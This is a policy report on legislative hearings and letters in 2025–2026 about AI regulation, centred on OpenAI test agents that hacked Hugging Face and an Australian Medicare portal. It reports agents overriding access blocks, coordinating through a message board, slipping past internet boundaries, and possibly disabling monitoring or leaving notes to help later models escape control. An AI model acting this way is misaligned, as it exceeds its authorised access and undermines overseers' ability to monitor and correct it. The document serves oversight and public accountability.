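The change began before the 2025 hearing. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. The bill was milder than Altman's proposal to the Senate because it did not require a licence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that such rules belonged at the federal level and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that he would also prefer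 Congress to act but that it had not. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership between government and industry that would also relieve companies of state AI laws.

OpenAI explains this by saying that approvals would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, and that separate state laws would be costly to follow and easy to get wrong. It has not changed its position that small companies and researchers should be exempt from the heaviest rules, and that national governments should write the rules for the most capable models.

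Why Altman dropped the licence proposal itself is harder to explain. He had proposed it for models more powerful than those of 2023, and by 2025 OpenAI was selling such models. He might have learned in the meantime that they were safer than expected, or that licensing systems work badly. His remark about regulation going too far suggests the latter, but he did not tell the committee what experience had changed his view.

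Critics argue that a licence would have been hardest on small rivals and on developers who give their models away, and that OpenAI risked little by asking for one when Congress was unlikely to create it. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law while Altman was calling for regulation in public. The critics say Altman adapted to his audience, proposing a licence to Blumenthal in 2023 and light-touch regulation to Cruz in 2025. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with a sincere change of mind, since the arguments about China became more prominent over the same two years.

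Altman made the same case in Washington in June 2026, asking lawmakers to fund government testing but not to require approvals, Stanciuc reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson called their meeting very good and productive and spoke of a light-touch framework, according to The Next Web.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. This was a real change from the voluntary partnership of 2025, though mandatory rules need not include licensing. A law can require a company to test its models, report accidents and admit inspectors without giving any official the power to forbid a release. A national law could also override state laws, as OpenAI had wanted for two years.

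A bill that Senator Mark Warner brought to the Senate floor on 29 September is one example of a middle ground. Under it, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards, and developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). This is closer to inspection than to licensing, though the difference would be small if the board could stop a model that failed its standards.

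Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets one senator block a bill, and Cruz did. He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that a federal law also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. On the same day, Altman and other chief executives were at the White House to sign a voluntary accord.

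### What Congress asked after the Hugging Face attack

Altman returned to Capitol Hill on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. He met Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and was also due to see Warner, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026). He told reporters that he and the senators had discussed the attack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus. He mainly talked about OpenAI's coming models. Warner had also invited Huang that week.

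The first request from the House came on 3 August, when Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked Altman for a briefing on how the models had got past OpenAI's safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published the request in *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). As chairman, Ogles could have held a public hearing on the subject, but he and Ramirez asked for a briefing instead.

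A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went further in a letter to Johnson (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). The 19 signatories asked for open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and independent experts would also speak. They wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation could prevent a repeat. They also raised the executives' own predictions of mass unemployment and said Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. In late September Johnson still did not commit to any legislation and promised only to keep "steady hands at the wheel".

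Casar and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI 23 much more technical questions the same day. They first demanded the logs, the step-by-step records of what the models had done (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also asked what exact instructions OpenAI had given the models and how it had scored them, because a badly designed score can reward cheating. They asked about a Reuters report of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, whether the models had disabled any monitoring themselves, and whether a model had left notes to help later models escape OpenAI's controls.

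In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to add safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of risk. The members wrote that in February 2026 the company had released a model it rated as high risk for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework prescribed. OpenAI had argued that the model could not work independently for long periods, but had also admitted that it lacked good tests for that ability. The members asked how OpenAI would comply with the framework now that its models had spent days hacking another company.

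### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. OpenAI wrote that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", that it would watch more closely which tools its AI systems used, and that it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. For the history of the attack, it referred the members to its own report, a conference talk, and investigations by other organisations, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety.

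Casar (2026) called OpenAI's response "insufficient" on 2 September. The company had not released the logs. It had given its chosen investigators six days of supervised access, and they could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Casar still used their reports against the company. Some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had first got through OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. Its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued each time.

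Casar listed the questions that he considered unanswered:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing
- what had happened in the reported cases of disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests
- what risk level the company had given the models, when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident
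- what had happened to the passwords and data that the models took
- whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had guardrails to prevent another such incident

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish raw logs. Records of a successful attack could show others how to repeat it, and they may contain another company's data. Those reasons do not explain why OpenAI would not say how many incidents there had been or when it had classified a model. Legal caution might explain this, since any figure could appear in a lawsuit.

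Casar thought Anthropic did no better. It had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). In his letter to Amodei, Casar (2026) added that the company had not said whether it would hold back from self-improving AI until it had guardrails. Casar is hardly neutral, as he was preparing to sponsor a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but he published both companies' replies, so readers can check his complaints against them. He gave both companies until 15 September to reply again.

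### Hawley's investigation

Unlike Casar, Hawley belonged to the majority and chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, so he could open an investigation and call a hearing himself. In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, he asked 16 questions and demanded internal records by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its published report and of being "reckless" in continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports his complaint that the outside investigators had not seen enough of what led up to the attack or followed it. He also asked Altman who would be liable "when AI goes rogue".

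Two Democratic senators wrote to Altman at about the same time. Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to communicate with one another. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information they could use to assess the company's models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the senators' inquiries by saying that the incident was an important warning and that the company had already investigated it and published a detailed report. No fuller reply to Hawley appears to be public.

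Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, a day before OpenAI's answers were due. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) mentions no company witness. Chris Painter, president of METR, told the senators that AI agents could now do tasks that take human experts days. The agents are so fast and numerous that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. He asked the government and the companies to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong.

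Painter was independent of OpenAI, and METR had investigated the incident. But METR had only the access that OpenAI allowed it, so he could not fill the gaps that Hawley had complained about three weeks earlier. Only OpenAI could have told the subcommittee who decided to continue the tests after the 27 June warning, and why. Neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have testified to Congress between the July disclosures and early December. Huang testified in December, but about chip smuggling.

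### Which approach produced the most information?

The public hearings of 2023 and 2025 are the best source for what executives believed, or wanted senators to think they believed. Readers can compare Altman's testimony of May 2023 with that of May 2025 using the transcripts. The official record of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), runs to more than 1,400 pages and includes letters from outsiders such as the AI company Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Most of the testimony was about the future, so senators learned much more about what Altman feared and what he would do about it than about how OpenAI ran its tests or who could stop them.

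Closed meetings put the least on the record. The only public account of Altman's meetings on 29 July is his remark that the hack came up a little. The meetings may still have been useful to the senators, since an executive can describe in private a security flaw that would be dangerous to reveal in public. But a senator who hears something alarming in a private meeting often cannot repeat it, and nobody outside the room can hold the executive to what they said.

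The written questions of August 2026 produced more information about a company's conduct than the earlier hearings had, even though the companies ignored many of them. A witness at a hearing can talk until a senator's few minutes run out, but everyone can see when a company leaves a written question blank. OpenAI also committed in its answers to specific changes, such as the shutdown system, that legislators can ask about later. However, the federal law against false statements to Congress covers investigations under a committee's authority and probably does not cover a reply to a group of minority members, so a false answer to them would carry less legal risk than one to Hawley's subcommittee.

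Much of what Congress knew about the attack by September, including the number of agents, the message board and the ignored warnings, came from reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published on 26 August, rather than from the sources above. OpenAI was under pressure from Congress when it released them, but also from customers and the press, so it is hard to say how much the letters influenced the release.

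### Congress in December 2026

Republicans control both chambers until early January. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that the Democrats have chosen Schumer to be Senate majority leader again. When control changes, Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his investigation will continue with the same powers only if a Democratic chair takes it up. That could well happen, because Blumenthal and other Democrats have been asking OpenAI similar questions. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed before control changes, including Warner's and a House proposal to let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models.

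Members of both parties are circulating draft legislation. The leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models and mandatory incident reporting, according to CityNews. All of these would regularly give Congress the facts that Casar had to request by letter. Lawmakers have not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws, or on whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Hawley wants mandatory testing before release and developer liability for harm, which puts him closer to many Democrats than to his own party's leadership.

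Democratic chairs will be able to call Altman and Amodei to testify without Republican agreement. Passing a law will be harder, because Democrats will have to win over some Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and will then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In August Trump said that lawmakers wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

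## What did company witnesses tell the Australian and British parliaments in 2026?

In Sydney on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's witness apologised that one of the company's AI agents had broken into an Australian government health website and that the company had been slow to report it. He said OpenAI would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents. He also gave a dated account of the company's conduct, which parliament could later compare with the Australian government's own emails. A week later, in London, OpenAI and Anthropic told a House of Commons committee that AI safety rules should be at least partly binding, while Google DeepMind and Meta avoided endorsing binding rules.

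### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has a website where researchers can look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by having it research public spending on medicines. When the site blocked its access to some information, the model, working as an agent, got in anyway and reached files that were not public. It was already early on 19 June in Australia, so some accounts give that date. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

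The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. It also read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it deleted anything.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident at the time. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it began searching old records of its agents' behaviour, and by 12 August its security team had written up the incident. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at the agency's address for security tip-offs from the public. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly. The breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government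 health portal* (2026).

Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that an email to a public mailbox was an unacceptable way to notify a government, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" but its impact "relatively minor". Both descriptions seem fair, because the agent took statistics from a government system that had denied its request for them, but those statistics would be of little value to a criminal.

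The number of websites involved grew over the following fortnight. Albanese named three besides Medicare's that the agents might have contacted. Marles said those contacts appeared to be "entirely normal" and had yielded only public information. By the Sydney hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites. Documents released in November also cast doubt on Marles's description, showing that before the agent turned to Medicare, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the three bodies Albanese had named.

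### What OpenAI told the Sydney hearing

Both houses of the Australian Parliament had set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to Clayton Utz, three weeks before OpenAI told the government about the breach. The opposition proposed the committee and the government backed it, according to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026). Parliament had not created it to investigate a cyber incident, but by October it was the obvious place to ask about one. A separate Senate inquiry had invited Altman and Amodei to appear on 1 October, but neither did.

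Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to appear before the Australian committee. He began by apologising and said that OpenAI "should have handled our responsibilities better" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company had apologised to Australians in a blog post the week before, so the members learned more from his answers to their questions than from the apology.

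Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he now thought this had been a mistake, and that it was better to warn people with partial information and to use channels that reach several parts of a government. In September the company had given a similar reason, saying it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

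There is a reasonable case for waiting, because first reports of a cyber incident are often wrong and OpenAI had many to sort through. It has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents caused by agents acting in ways nobody intended. But the owner of a system is usually best placed to find out what happened to it, and can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. While OpenAI kept checking, anyone else who found the same weakness in the Medicare site could have used it.

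When a questioner suggested that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, Kwon agreed. The government had learned of the intrusion into its system only because the company responsible looked for it and reported it, which a less careful company might not have done. Albanese had already asked investigators to find out why government systems failed to detect the agent.

The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for other incidents, partly with its own AI models. It had set aside about 7,000 specialised chips for the review, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Kwon told the committee that the review covered tests going back to November 2025. He said it had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, though he did not rule out finding some later. The committee can't judge from these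 figures, which measure effort, how many incidents the search would miss. An outsider would need access to the same records to estimate that.

Kwon also said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, update them regularly, and monitor new models more closely during training. He said the share of its computing power used for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". The committee would need the earlier percentage to judge the size of the increase.

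He described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, since other people might use agents to break in deliberately. The advice was sound, but awkward coming from OpenAI, whose own agent had just broken into a website. The breach's simplicity also counts against the company, because the agent did not need exceptional skill to do something OpenAI had never intended.

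Andrew Hastie, an opposition member of the committee, gave Kwon 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers that AI was worth having. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Australians were more likely to see AI as a risk (44 per cent) than an opportunity (17 per cent) in an August survey by JWS Research, taken before the Medicare breach became public.

### What Anthropic told it

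Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, had no Australian breach to report. He said that if the company found one, it would notify the government "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman took as a dig at OpenAI. Orr also said Anthropic would welcome mandatory reporting. Jeffrey Bleich, the company's international special envoy, said recent incidents had shown that some of the risks from AI were "no longer theoretical".

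Orr had the easier job because he was describing what Anthropic would do, while Kwon had to explain OpenAI's past actions. But the committee can still hold Anthropic to his answer if the company ever finds an Australian case.

### How Kwon's account compares with the government's emails

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. In Australian dates, 97 days passed between the breach and the public announcement:

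| Period | Days | Who knew about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, on OpenAI's account |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and, gradually, Australian officials |

OpenAI's security team had written up the breach about three weeks before Altman met Marles in early September. This fits Kwon's evidence that others at OpenAI, though not Altman, knew of it at the time of the meeting. Services Australia took no action until its staff opened the email, twelve weeks after the agent got in, which supports Kwon's concession about discovery.

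His reason for the delay is harder to check, because Australian emails cannot show what OpenAI's staff were doing between 12 August and 10 September. The company's message offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and it was fairly specific about what the agent had read and created, as one would expect if engineers had spent time on it. But OpenAI described an intrusion that had already happened as a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to an inbox for the public. The agency's staff started checking on Monday 14 September and took about a day to confirm that the weakness was real. OpenAI had far more incidents to examine, but it could surely have sent a first warning about this one in less than a month.

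The government was slow too. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, so OpenAI was not alone in wanting to settle the facts before going public. Albanese was right that the company had used a poor channel, but that doesn't explain the whole delay.

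A reporting law of the kind both companies endorsed would have shortened only part of the 97 days. If OpenAI had been required to report a breach within a few days of finding it, the government would have known by mid-August, before Altman's meeting with Marles. A longer deadline might have changed nothing. US Senator Mark Warner's bill would normally allow 30 days, and OpenAI's 29 days would have met that limit if counted from 12 August. No reporting deadline would have helped in the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't know there was anything to report. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents during tests. Kwon promised more monitoring, but as a company policy, which OpenAI can change.

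Australia has not yet decided what its law should require. A government taskforce is examining the breach and the state's own procedures, with forensic help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. It is also considering whether OpenAI committed an offence under computer intrusion laws. Those laws predate AI agents, and Marles said the review would examine whether they were still fit for purpose. The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

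### What the Commons committee wanted to know

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 22 September, three weeks before the hearing, with a sample of what it might ask:

- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or should the law require testing before release?
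- Do they accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, including deception by a model and signs that human control may be failing?
- What stops competition between companies, or between countries, from becoming a race to the bottom on safety, and which international requirements should be compulsory?

The letters contained ten questions. Some concerned access to models and training data for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a model's release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). The committee asked for written answers before the session. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote that recent warnings had shown British policy and international agreements were "not yet fit for the future", as LBC's *Meta, Google,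 OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported.

Byrne told Wired that he wanted the session to expose the differences between the companies and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. The order of witnesses helped him, because four former employees spoke first and the MPs immediately put their evidence to the companies. The four included people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. Officials came last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies had known the main questions for three weeks, so a vague answer on 13 October was probably deliberate.

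### How the four companies answered

Press accounts of the session record these answers to the three published questions:

| | Compulsory testing before release | Compulsory incident reporting | Preventing a race to the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some rules should be binding, but no specific answer on testing reported | Yes, as the first binding rule | Cited a model it had decided not to release; supports an international convention |
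| Anthropic | Rules should be binding; no detail on testing reported | Covered by its general support for binding rules | No direct answer reported |
| Google DeepMind | Would rather work on standards | No direct answer reported | No direct answer reported |
| Meta | Pointed to Britain's existing regulators | No direct answer reported | No direct answer reported |

Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave the plainest answer on the law, saying that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. He was more guarded about Anthropic's own products. "For our deployed models, we think they are safe", he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, adding that the company was still learning how people used them. He saw cyber security as the most immediate risk, since Anthropic's Mythos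 model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. He also accepted that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

The word "deployed" leaves out what happens during testing. The agent that broke into the Medicare site was an unreleased model in a test, and so were the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's incidents, which it disclosed in July, also happened during testing. A company can be right that the products it sells are safe and still cause harm with a model the public has never used.

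Tom Duff Gordon, who holds the equivalent post at OpenAI, told the MPs in October that some requirements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and that relying on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models. Press accounts do not record whether he would accept a legal requirement for testing before release. In September he had said that OpenAI supported stricter British rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful systems, and had urged the government to use the political opening to legislate, according to Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología*. He wanted the law to leave out start-ups with less powerful systems.

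When the committee asked about a race to the bottom, Duff Gordon pointed to GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI had just called off. "We found it didn't refuse enough", he said, adding that its alignment had not progressed far enough either. A company loses money and attention when it gives up a planned release, so this is real evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety first. It is weaker evidence about competition. OpenAI set the test, judged the result and could have decided differently, and its decision does not stop a rival from releasing a similar model.

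When asked whether he supported a binding legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Standards matter because a law that requires "safe" models is of little use until engineers agree how to measure safety, and because they can apply in many countries at once. But Larter did not say whether he wanted governments to make them compulsory.

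Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already has regulators for particular sectors and so was not starting from scratch. His view had not changed much since 25 February, when he told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the British approach was "really thoughtful and sensible", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Some of the committee's evidence supports him, since several regulators had said they were short of resources more than legal powers. A regulator for banking or medicine can deal with AI in a bank or a hospital, but it is less clear which regulator would have been responsible for an agent that entered a government website during an American company's test.

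Press accounts record no answer from any of the four companies on executives' personal responsibility or on whether the AISI should see their training data. Infobae and LBC reported only what the witnesses said aloud, so some of the answers may have been fuller in writing.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

MPs also asked what the companies would do if Britain's intelligence agencies or the AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would check the warning at once and treat it as a top priority. If the company controlled the model, it could pause training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported.

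These promises are limited because the company would decide whether the evidence was convincing, and it might not be able to switch the model off. Both men explained that other firms sometimes run their models on infrastructure the developer doesn't fully control. Open-weight models are even harder to switch off because anyone can download and keep copies, which the developer cannot recall.

The officials on the last panel could offer little reassurance. Henry de Zoete, the director of the AISI, said the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, and he acknowledged that it cannot stop a company from releasing a model the institute considers dangerous. When an MP asked whether the whole regime was voluntary, Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, said that for the moment it was. The officials' testimony helped Byrne's argument more than anything the companies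 said, because they run the system.

Even the institute's access to models, which depends on voluntary agreements, is uncertain. The day before the hearing, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, there had been reports in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The AISI had also written that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A promise by a company's European policy head to cooperate with British testers may therefore depend on a decision in Washington.

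### The committee's report and the government's response

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a longer inquiry into AI the day after the hearing and published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report called for legislation. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party, so the call did not come only from the opposition.

The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Several closely match what happened at the hearing five weeks earlier: the AISI has no legal right to see a model, nobody independent has to verify a developer's safety claims, companies do not have to report incidents, and no official has the power to stop an unsafe release. Developers promised the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether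 they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

The committee recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AISI. The regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee also wants compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, and protected channels for whistleblowers. The former employees had described contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from raising concerns.

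The proposed powers would cover models in development as well as those on sale, so they would deal with the kind of accident that Booth-Smith's answer left out. But they would be hard to use abroad. A British regulator could ban a model from the British market, but OpenAI could still train and test it in California, and an agent being tested there can reach a British website as easily as one reached an Australian website. The committee partly recognised this and asked ministers to publish, within three months, negotiating objectives for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. It added that talks abroad must not delay safeguards at home.

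On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told another Commons committee that the world was at a "tipping point" on AI, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. One of its four principles is that developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and to work with the AISI. The reporting principle is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would accept as law. But a G20 agreement would not itself oblige companies to report anything, and Burnham's request to them was not binding.

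### How much did the witnesses' jobs matter?

Kwon could explain a decision made at OpenAI's headquarters and say it had been wrong. He gave a reason for the decision and described who knew, so Australians could compare his account with the emails Gallagher released seven weeks later.

As regional policy heads, Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith were well placed to say what laws their companies would accept, and the British hearing produced more on that subject than the Australian one. On other subjects, they mainly made conditional promises, which nobody can check until a British agency warns them about a model. Duff Gordon gave a reason for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the committee would probably have needed a witness who took part in it to learn which tests the model failed and whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for releasing it.

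Seniority does not account for all of the difference. Sherman held a company-wide post at Meta, as deputy chief privacy officer for policy, when he appeared in February, and in October he gave the MPs less than the two regional heads did. OpenAI also had a reason to be forthcoming in Sydney, because it had broken into a government system, the government had said so publicly, and the company wanted to keep doing business in Australia. The Commons committee was asking four companies about rules in general, and Google DeepMind and Meta risked little by disappointing it.

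The British government spoke privately to two AI company leaders. On the Saturday before he spoke to MPs, Burnham asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about the pace of progress. He planned to speak to Altman within days.

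## What are the international AI summits for, and what do executives do there?

The British government started the AI summit series in 2023 so that countries could agree on the dangers of the most advanced models and on how to test for them. Later hosts added their own aims, and the February 2026 summit in New Delhi was partly a trade fair. Executives give speeches at the summits, meet heads of government and announce deals. At the first summit they also discussed testing with governments in private. The summits helped create a regular scientific report on AI risks and government institutes that test AI models, but they have not produced a rule that binds any company.

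### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a meeting in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Nothing came of it until 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and companies to a summit on the risks of frontier AI.

His government set five objectives, listed in the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Four concerned safety: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for countries to work together on them, measures for individual companies to take, and joint research. The fifth was to show how AI could do good if developed safely. The technology minister, Michelle Donelan, said the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation", according to RTÉ's *Elon Musk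 says good for UK, US and China to align*.

About 150 people came to the Bletchley summit. On the first day, ministers, executives, academics and campaigners talked in round-table groups, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intentional or not, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration set no deadlines.

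China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, signed alongside the United States. Rappler reported that some members of Sunak's party had criticised him for inviting China.

The second day was smaller and largely closed to the public, and Britain did not invite China. Sunak chaired two sessions. In the first, a small group of governments and international bodies discussed their priorities for the next five years, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). Companies joined the second session. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, reached a non-binding understanding with governments on testing new models before release.

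Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Anthropic published Amodei's speech as *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He told governments that AI developers can predict that their models will improve but not when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might suddenly turn out to have a rocket booster. Anthropic's answer was a safety framework made of if-then rules. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not release it or train a more powerful one until specified safeguards were in place. Amodei called such policies a prototype for regulation and said they were no substitute for it. He hoped the governments in the room would turn the best parts of each company's policy into testing and auditing rules with proper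 oversight.

The summit had one practical effect before it opened. On 27 October seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published their safety policies at the British government's urging, so anyone could read and criticise them. Companies want to look cooperative by the time a summit starts, and officials can use that date as a deadline.

Musk's most public appearance came after the talks, when Sunak interviewed him on a small stage at Lancaster House in London. Musk said it would be good for Britain, the United States and China to agree on AI safety, and defended the decision to invite China.

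Several participants at Bletchley Park wanted to go much further than the declaration. They suggested giving voluntary commitments legal force, requiring developers in some circumstances to prove a model safe before deploying it, and letting governments test models early in training. Others wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants agreed to discuss these ideas again at the summits in South Korea and France, but neither summit made any of them a requirement.

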